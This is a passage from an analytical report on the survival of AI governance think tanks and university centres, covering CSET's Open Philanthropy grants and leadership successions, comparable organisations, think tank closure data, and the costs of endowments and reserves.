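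| Group | Was a successor ready? | Was there a second funder? | Did the host help? | Did the work continue elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Yes, twice | Many, but none known to match the first | Yes, but apparently not with money | Partly, in government and at RAND |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes, foundations | At first | Yes, outside the university |
| Center for AI Policy | Yes | Not one large enough | It had none | Very little |
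| Stanford Internet Observatory | Yes | Not in time | It kept some of the work | Partly |
| RAND | Yes | Yes, the US government | It has none | It did not need to |

### CSET loses its founder

Open Philanthropy treated its launch grant to CSET as a bet. It said that the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started, and that leadership matters more in a new organisation than in an old one.

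Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, left in March 2021, just over two years after the centre launched, for three White House posts in technology and national security (CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*). Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science from the start, became interim director and later permanent director.

That August, Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million in general support for CSET over three years. It had presumably reconsidered its support, as it had said it would, and decided that CSET was worth funding without Matheny. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and the new one validated CSET's work.

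Matheny's departure was about as easy as a founder's departure can be. He had not quarrelled with anyone in public, and he went to a job where he could use CSET's research. CSET had also spent two years building a record and still had plenty of its first grant left. An organisation would have a much harder time if its founder left in the first six months or took half the staff to a rival.

### How much Open Philanthropy gave

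Published figures for Open Philanthropy's support of CSET differ, and the funder's grant pages explain why. In 2021, CSET announced a $42 million increase, but the largest grant that year was $38.92 million. The Washington Examiner put the total from 2019 to 2021 at $97 million, while CSET put its total funding at over $100 million.

| Grant | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch |
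| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| After August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Risks of biological research that could be misused |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

The last of these grants came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme rather than its AI programme. It and the August grant add up to $42.25 million, which is almost certainly CSET's $42 million. The Examiner's $97 million matches the total without the $8 million grant from January 2021. That grant is easy to overlook, and even Murdick described the later money as CSET's second funding. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) lists Open Philanthropy's gifts as $100 million or more, which fits the total with that grant included. On that total, Open Philanthropy would have provided between about 61% and 93% of CSET's funding, slightly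 more than the Examiner's figure implies.

The grants' original terms would have ended in 2024, but CSET said in its announcement that the money covered 2019 to 2025. Spread evenly over those seven years, $105.25 million is about $15 million a year. CSET probably spent less than that at first, when it had few staff, and more later.

Murdick valued the terms of this money as well as the amount, saying it let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. CSET also had about four years' notice of when the money would run out, which few grantees get.

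### From Murdick to Toner

Helen Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025, four months before the end of the period Open Philanthropy's funding was meant to cover. CSET again chose someone from its founding team. Toner was its first director of strategy and later ran a programme of research grants for outside scientists.

CSET replaced its director of analysis, its second most important manager, at about the same time. Cara LaPointe took over that autumn, and Igor Mikolic-Torreira, the first person to hold the post, became a non-resident scholar. In October CSET set up a six-member advisory board, which included Alan Estevez, a former official who had overseen American export controls. Toner used the change of leadership to review CSET's strategy, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

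CSET still called Toner its interim director when she testified to the Senate on 22 April 2026. By July, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director, so the appointment seems to have become permanent. Of the eight people Open Philanthropy named in its account of CSET's launch, only Toner and the lead analyst, William Hannas, were still on staff. A third, Michael Sulmeyer, was an affiliate.

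Georgetown helped with both successions. Joel Hellman, the dean of the Walsh School of Foreign Service, praised Matheny in a note to staff when he left and publicly backed Toner when she took over. The university also found Murdick another job, leading research on how students and professors can work with AI (Georgetown University's *A Q&A with Dewey Murdick, Leader of Georgetown's New AI Learning Incubator*). An independent think tank can rarely offer a departing director a good post in the same institution. Such a post makes it easier for a director to leave on friendly terms and keeps someone who knows the organisation's history easy to consult.

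CSET also benefited from working on a subject that suited its host. Hellman told The Hoya that the school had been designed to study what drives changes in global security, and that CSET was doing exactly that. By then, more than 70 of the school's students had worked on CSET's reports. FHI's host faculty, by contrast, had little use for most of what FHI produced.

### What pays for CSET now?

The Hoya reported in 2021 that CSET relied on organisations outside Georgetown for its funding, and there is no sign that the university has since taken over the cost. CSET therefore needed new donors before 2026. Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that CSET would diversify its funding the following year.

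CSET did find more donors. Its published list grew from 13 entries in the 2023 report to 20 in the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and 30 by September 2026. The latest list includes several companies, which were absent from the 2023 list. CSET has also started a membership scheme, the CSET Forum, for companies, foundations and individuals who want to support it and have closer contact with its experts.

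Open Philanthropy is missing from the list of people and organisations that gave money in 2025.

| Gift in 2025 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Eric Schmidt, NobleReach Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, Nvidia, Richard Danzig |

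Google.org, Google's charity, gave $2 million, according to CSET's *Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding*. CSET raised between about $3.4 million and about $16 million that year, depending on how much the other donors gave within the limits set by their bands on this list and by CSET's list of lifetime gifts.

A rough estimate of CSET's needs starts from $15 million a year, or about $240,000 for each of the 63 full-time staff it had in 2023. At that rate, the 49 people on its staff page in July 2026 would cost almost $12 million a year. The gifts of 2025 might therefore have covered anywhere from less than four months to a whole year. The range is wide mostly because CSET has not published how much Craig Falls gave.

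Open Philanthropy may still be funding CSET even though its name is missing from the list. The list covers new gifts, and CSET may still have had money left from the 2021 grants. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, could also have made a new grant in 2026. CSET's list of lifetime donors would not necessarily reveal one, because it puts Open Philanthropy in an open-ended band of $10 million or more and still used the old name in September 2026. The public record does not show who has paid for most of CSET's work since the end of 2025.

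The new grants that CSET has described in detail have a shorter term or a narrower purpose than Open Philanthropy's. In October 2024 the Hewlett Foundation gave $275,000 for 12 months (Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*). CSET would need about 55 grants of that size every year to match Open Philanthropy's average annual funding. The Google.org grant pays for one project, ATLAS, which uses language models to make data about scientific research easier to search. Toner has made ATLAS one of CSET's four priorities for 2026. The project builds on CSET's existing map of scientific research, so the idea may well have been CSET's own. But CSET cannot use the grant to switch suddenly to another subject, as it could with Open Philanthropy's general support.

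### Has CSET shrunk?

CSET has fewer staff than it had at its peak, and probably publishes less.

| Date | Staff | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 50 full-time | More than 120 reports since 2019 |
| 2023 | 63 full-time | More than 100 analyses in the year |
| 2024 | No figure | More than 80 analyses in the year |
| September 2025 | About 50 | No total for the year |
| July 2026 | 49 named on its website | No total yet |

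The September 2025 figure comes from an interview in which Toner spoke of leading a 50-person team (CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice in the AI Safety*). The July 2026 count leaves out non-resident fellows and affiliates but may include part-time staff. If it includes part-time staff, the fall since 2023 is larger than the 22% shown in the table.

Most of this fall came before the end of 2025, so CSET did not suddenly lose a fifth of its people when the grant period ended. CSET has announced no redundancies. It may have let posts lapse to make the money last, and some staff may have left for reasons unrelated to money.

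The publication counts are harder to compare because the 2023 figure combines at least 50 reports with at least 50 blog posts and commentaries, and CSET doesn't break down the 2024 figure in the same way. Its newsletter went from 15 issues to 11 over the same period, although subscribers rose from about 11,000 to 12,000. CSET was apparently already producing less in 2024, when Open Philanthropy was still its main funder.

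CSET's Foundational Research Grants programme, which Toner used to run, may have ended. It paid outside groups for technical work, including OpenMined, a non-profit that helped the British government examine Anthropic's AI models without exposing the company's secrets. CSET chose new grantees at the end of 2024, but its report for 2025 has no section on the programme. Ending the grants would save money without dismissing staff, though CSET has not said that it did this.

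CSET's remaining staff have continued to do substantial work despite the loss of 14 people. In 2025 they analysed nearly 3,000 contracts to find out which Chinese companies supply AI to China's military. The Wall Street Journal covered the results, and the chair of the House committee on China spoke at a conference based partly on them. CSET has since published the first of a series on what the Chinese military is trying to buy. This research depends on CSET's translators and data scientists, who would be hard to replace if the team broke up.

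### AI Now leaves its university

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Whittaker left to advise the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who had both worked at AI Now under its founders, took over as its leaders, and the institute became independent of the university.

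AI Now does not seem to have published a detailed explanation of why it left or what the university let it take. It kept its name, which a university would normally own, so the two sides probably parted on reasonable terms. The institute still exists several years later, and Kak represented it at a discussion of AI governance in Washington on 11 September 2026, alongside a member of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

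AI Now's move resembles GovAI's departure from Oxford. Both groups had a leader from inside and funders who would support them outside a university. AI Now criticises technology companies more sharply than GovAI does and draws on different foundations, so its case adds some evidence. But neither case shows what happens to a centre that tries to leave without those advantages, since a centre that fails in the attempt may close without attracting much attention.

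### When the money stopped

Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy in 2023, and Jason Green-Lowe then succeeded him as executive director. The centre kept lobbying Congress under Green-Lowe until 2025, when it could no longer raise enough money to continue.

A university could hardly have rescued the centre, because universities face limits on lobbying. The centre lacked a second large donor willing to pay for advocacy. The text of its draft law still exists, but its relationships with congressional staff have probably lapsed, because the staff had no particular reason to keep in touch after the lobbyists left.

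The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse and disinformation, lost its founder and its first grants at almost the same time. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, stepped down as director in late 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the group after lawsuits and a Republican investigation in Congress. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure and said that the founding grants were about to run out, but that work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership. Both explanations may be right, because lawsuits and subpoenas can deter donors as well as universities.

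Some of the observatory's research continued at Stanford under a faculty member, while all of the Center for AI Policy's staff lost their jobs. A university can save part of a group if it wants to and the work resembles what it already does.

### RAND, where the founders are long gone

RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948, and its first five presidents served for almost 15 years on average. Jason Matheny became the sixth in July 2022, after working at the White House. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led RAND since 2011, and the board announced Matheny's appointment four weeks before he started (citybiz's *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022)).

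RAND was paying for research on technology and security, mostly with US government money, long before philanthropists took an interest in AI governance. Open Philanthropy added $5.5 million in April 2023, nine months after Matheny arrived. It had already backed him at CSET, so it probably chose RAND partly because it trusted him. RAND was still active in AI policy in 2026, when it helped review the International AI Safety Report.

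RAND would survive the loss of both Matheny and Coefficient Giving, but its AI policy programme might shrink or close. RAND does not appear to publish how much of the programme depends on philanthropy, and government clients may not want to pay for the same research. If a grant ended, researchers could keep their jobs by moving to other RAND projects, but that would not protect the work the grant had funded. A donor judging whether the programme will last can therefore learn more from its budget than from RAND's age.

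RAND is independent of philanthropists but depends on government instead. A large cut in federal research contracts could hurt it more than any foundation could, and would hurt university centres and other think tanks with federal contracts at the same time.

### Insiders and outsiders

The small groups that promoted an insider have had steadier leadership than those that recruited a professor from elsewhere. Among the insiders, Murdick led CSET for more than four years, and Ben Garfinkel was still leading GovAI four years after it left Oxford. Among the outside recruits, Matthew Connelly stayed at CSER for only 18 months, and Eva Vivalt resigned from the Global Priorities Institute before it closed.

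Connelly and Vivalt both came from large North American universities. A professor with a permanent job to return to can easily leave a small institute with uncertain funding, whereas somebody who has spent years building the institute may have more reason to stay. Insiders also already know the funders and administrators, so they can start work on the day the founder leaves.

There are too few cases to make this a rule. Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and an insider might have done the same. An outsider succeeded at RAND, but RAND had an experienced board and enough money to attract strong candidates. Groups with a capable deputy may also be better run in other ways, which would help them survive no matter who took over. Still, before making a grant, a funder can easily ask who would run the group if its director left next month, and whether that person has met the main donors.

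## How long do such groups usually last, and what would make one permanent?

Nobody has measured how long AI governance groups usually last, and most are too young for anyone to try. Evidence from other fields is limited for think tanks and somewhat better for university centres. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the American engineering centres whose founding government grants had ended still existed when researchers checked, though many had much less money. An endowment can make a group almost permanent, but a centre that costs £2 million a year would need about £50 million, and its university could still close it.

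### What the directories leave out

*The On Think Tanks State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) used data on 3,164 organisations from the Open Think Tank Directory, the largest source on think tanks, and found that their average age was 33 years. About 67% were non-profits and 16% were university institutes.

The average think tank may last much less than 33 years, because the directory's editors remove organisations that close. Suppose that ten think tanks opened in 1992, nine closed after five years and one was still open in 2025. The directory would then show an average age of 33 years, although the ten had lasted less than eight years on average.

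More than 63% of the 3,055 organisations with a known founding year opened between 1990 and 2019, according to On Think Tanks' *Think tanks don't just happen* (2026). Earlier decades may show fewer openings partly because think tanks founded then have had longer to disappear. The Open Think Tank Directory also covers some subjects better than others because it grew out of lists that particular funders commissioned, according to On Think Tanks' *Ten years of the Open Think Tank Directory* (2026).

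On Think Tanks also surveys the sector every year, but closed organisations cannot respond. It began recording an identifier for each respondent only in 2026, according to its *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026). It should eventually be able to follow the same think tanks from year to year and calculate a survival rate.

In a master's dissertation at the University of Manchester, Ailbhe Treacy found that 41 of the 898 British development charities in a database had closed between 2016 and 2021. That is 4.6%, or less than 1% a year. Small charities closed more often than large ones, and those founded between 2005 and 2015 were the most likely to close. Of the 21 that publicly explained their closure, 14 gave financial reasons, and 13 of those had lost a single source of funding. Two others closed because they had achieved their goals.

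A new AI think tank with one main donor looks much more like the charities that closed than like the average charity in the database, so its yearly risk of closing is probably higher than 1%. The count of closures may also be incomplete. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager (2023) warn in *Challenges in Assessing the Scope and Dynamics of the Nonprofit Sector* that finding out how many non-profits have closed is harder than it seems.

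### University centres after the first grant

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports Engineering Research Centers at universities for ten or eleven years and then expects them to fund themselves. By 2019, 39 of the 47 centres that had completed their term (83%) still existed, according to the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*. But four of the first 21 centres did not complete their term. Three failed a third-year review, and one lost its grant because of malfeasance. If later centres dropped out at the same rate, about two-thirds of all centres launched would have outlived their founding grants.

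Many of the centres that survived shrank. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors when 27 of 33 centres remained. More than 80% of the centres had less money than before. The median survivor had about $2 million a year, while a few large ones, including one with $50 million, raised the mean to $6 million. Two-thirds of the survivors had also changed their research field or the industry they worked with, so a donor who cared about the original subject might not count all of them as successes.

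The NSF has a second, cheaper programme of university centres that companies join for an annual fee. In *Research Center Sustainability and Survival*, Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues (2012) report a follow-up of all 70 centres whose NSF funding had ended. More than three-quarters were still running a year after it ended. About two-thirds were running at the time of the study, some more than 20 years after losing NSF funding.

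Companies each paid these centres $30,000 to $50,000 a year for research they could use, whereas an AI governance centre has little to sell and may not want AI companies as clients. Two-thirds is therefore probably a generous guess at the share of AI governance centres that would survive. Of the eleven organisations compared here, six are university centres, and four of those are still open. That is also two-thirds, but six is a tiny sample and two of the four are less than eight years old.

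Universities close centres in the humanities too. In February 2026 University College London announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies that July because the institute was not financially sustainable (*UCL axes 'utopian' Institute of Advanced Studies*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The institute opened in 2015 and was an umbrella for more than 20 research centres and networks. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre also belong to an umbrella institute, at Cambridge, but theirs teaches degree students.

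There is less evidence about founders. Gray and colleagues studied four centres that failed and listed poor succession planning among the causes, along with the loss of university support and the lack of a plan for when the grant ended. A centre at Villanova University recovered after its founding director died. The next director won more support from the university and switched to contract research, which brought in several million dollars a year. *Factors in the Success or Failure of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers*, a study of 23 centres, identifies the founders' personal qualities and their relations with the university as the best predictors of early success. That conclusion fits what happened to FHI, but it rests on the histories of only two of the 23. These cases don't allow an estimate of how likely a group is to survive its founder's departure.

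### The price of permanence

An endowment can last indefinitely if its managers spend no more than it earns after inflation and fees. A common assumption is that they can spend 4% a year, in which case a centre that costs £2 million a year needs an endowment of £50 million. At a more cautious 3%, it needs £67 million. Caution is sensible because salaries tend to rise faster than prices, so an endowment that only kept up with prices would pay for fewer researchers each decade.

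If Oxford had been able to invest Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant to FHI, the investment would have yielded about £530,000 a year. That might have paid for a director and a few researchers, the staff FHI had in its first years, but not for the much larger staff it had later.

Suppose a donor has $100 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy gave CSET. The next table is based on an assumed return of 4% a year after inflation on unspent money and a cost of $240,000 per staff member, the earlier estimate for CSET.

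| Spending per year | Staff | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 17 | Indefinitely |
| $5 million | 21 | 41 years |
| $8 million | 33 | 18 years |
| $10 million | 42 | 13 years |
| $14.3 million | 60 | 8 years |
| $16.7 million | 69 | 7 years |

The last two rows show the donor's $100 million spent over seven or six years, with investment returns adding about a year. Either plan pays for roughly four times as many people as the endowment does. The endowment would take 25 years to pay out as much as the donor put in.

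A donor could also fund a group to last somewhere between seven years and forever. A group that spent $8 million a year would be twice the size of the endowed one and would last 18 years, about as long as FHI did. Few donors seem to consider this, perhaps because foundations tend to plan around grants of three to five years.

### Who controls the endowment?

An endowment at a university belongs to the university, even if the donor restricts it to one centre. The centre receives the income, but the university still controls hiring, so a £50 million endowment would not have prevented the hiring freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

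If an endowed centre closes, the capital normally stays with the university, which must use it for the purpose in the gift agreement or, if that has become impossible, for a similar one. An endowment for "research on the future of humanity" might end up paying for a lecturer in ethics.

A think tank's board controls its endowment, so unless the gift agreement prevents it, a later board could spend the capital in a few years or take up subjects the donor never cared about. A charity that closes must normally pass what is left to another charity with similar aims, and the board usually chooses which.

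A donor can avoid some of these risks by giving the capital to a separate trust that pays whichever organisation is doing the work. Such a trust could have kept funding GovAI after it left Oxford in 2021. But a university may refuse to create permanent posts that depend on money it doesn't control.

### Cheaper ways to help a group last

Most donors cannot spare £50 million, though some of Anthropic's founders and staff soon could. The other tools cost much less, and most of them work differently in university centres than in independent think tanks.

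| Tool | University centre | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Long general support | Allows longer contracts, within the host's rules | The board can spend it on anything, including fundraising |
| Reserve | Sits in the university's accounts, and the host may restrict its use | The board can use it at once |
| Early notice and a final grant | The host has time to find staff other posts | Staff have time to raise money, merge or close properly |
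| Matching requirement | The host can match the grant with a permanent post | The group must find another donor |
| Paid succession planning | The host has to approve the new director | The board can hire a deputy directly |

Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long grants with few restrictions on subject are more valuable than big ones. But in a survey of 333 think tanks, Ulloa and colleagues found that unrestricted core funding did not guarantee growth or strategic stability. The two views are compatible, because a grant can be flexible but short. The survey also cannot show what would have happened to the same think tanks without core funding.

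Building reserves is probably the best use of money for a think tank that wants to last. On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey of 295 organisations, 22% had no reserves and another 18% had enough for less than three months. Think tanks in the main English-speaking countries were better off, with 55% holding enough for more than six months.

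A think tank that spends £2 million a year needs £1 million in reserve to cover six months, which takes ten years to build if it saves 5% of its income. Saving faster can be harmful. Stewart Nixon, of the Malaysian think tank IDEAS, said that organisations trying to reach 12 months of reserves often understaff their projects and exhaust their people. A donor could instead provide the £1 million in one grant, for a fiftieth of the cost of an endowment. Six months is enough time to negotiate with a main funder or arrange a merger, but not to replace the funder.

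The NSF tells its engineering centres from the start when their funding will end. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* advises them to start planning for that by their third year and to have a business plan by the fifth, and the NSF reduces its payments in the last two years. Even so, three-quarters of the directors whom Williams and Lewis surveyed thought the NSF had been too optimistic about the centres' ability to support themselves.

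Advance notice that funding will end helps only if grantees believe it. Every engineering centre that had disbanded by 2010 dated from the programme's first four years. Many centres from that period spent their final years applying for a second NSF award, but only three centres ever won one. Later centres realised that a renewal was unlikely and looked for other money sooner. An AI funder that hints at a renewal it may never grant could harm a grantee more than one that refuses outright.

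The NSF also never covered a centre's whole budget. It typically supplied between a third and a half of the income, so the centres already had other supporters when its funding ended. A matching requirement can have the same effect, but it is risky in a field with few large donors. A small think tank could spend a year looking for a matching grant, fail to find one, and lose the original grant too. Funders could start by requiring a small share of the budget, such as 10%, to come from elsewhere, and raise that share each year.

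Succession planning is the cheapest way to help a group last, because a year's overlap between a director and a successor costs one extra salary. A donor to a university group should first ask whether the university will accept the successor.

### Funders leave too

All these tools assume that the funder will keep its promises and still care about the subject. In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It wanted to concentrate on fewer areas that its leaders believed in and had time to follow, even though it expected its total giving to grow. A grantee could therefore lose its grant even if its work was excellent.

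Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Good Ventures had also decided not to fund research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, but it had reversed that decision by October 2025. A group working on that question with six months of reserves could have closed before the money became available.

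The Long-Term Future Fund is closing with money still in its account. Its managers decided in 2026 that they had more useful things to do than assess grants part-time. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and companies, also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. With the applicants' agreement, they passed almost all their open applications to Lightcone Commons, so most applicants did not have to reapply elsewhere.

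The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team. One of them explained that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. About a quarter of the remaining money will start a new fund under a different name. The same reasoning applies to a research group whose reputation depends on two or three people. If they leave, a donor who keeps the group going may preserve little more than its name.

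### Arq leaves a think tank

A programme can outgrow an independent organisation as well as a university. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that works on European technology policy, describes in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* how it built a large advanced AI team in two years. In 2026 its board decided to move that work into a new foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel, with its own funding and management. CFG will continue to study AI alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions.

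The board's stated reason was that AI changes so fast that it needs its own institution. This comes from the centre's public account, which omits financial details and the number of staff who will move. Still, the board approved the split and wished the new organisation well, whereas FHI never managed to leave its faculty. A think tank's board can approve a spin-out on its own, while at a university several offices may be involved in the decision.

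Spin-outs can last, as Ohio State University's welding research centre did. It became an independent non-profit early in its life, and by 2012 it was doing about $25 million of research a year, according to Gray and colleagues. But it had manufacturers to work for, which Arq does not. Arq is also new, so it has no record of its own and is at the age when the charities Treacy studied were most likely to close.

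### Should a centre be permanent?

Sandberg would have liked FHI to continue, but took some comfort that it "did not live past its time". He warned that organisations can lose their mission and keep using resources that newer ones need. FHI's method was to develop a neglected subject until others took it up, then move on. An endowment would have let it do this for longer, but would also have removed most of the pressure to stop if it ran out of good ideas.

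Some funders have a more urgent objection to endowment, because they expect the most important decisions about AI within the next decade. A donor who holds back $1 for a year can buy about $1.04 of research with it, but only if the research still matters by then. If the chance that it stops mattering is more than about 4% a year, the donor does better on average by spending the money now. Over ten years, 4% a year adds up to about one chance in three. A donor who sees more than a one-in-three chance that the decisive period will be over by 2036 should prefer spending to endowment.

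This calculation assumes that a group can use the money as well today as later, which was not true of FHI after 2018. It also assumes that governance research loses its value once the big decisions are made, but governments will have to apply and amend whatever rules they adopt, and they may need independent advice for decades. To allow for both possibilities, a donor could spend most of the money within ten years and endow one or two senior posts with the rest. At £160,000 a year, the rough cost of CSER's director, each post would need about £4 million.
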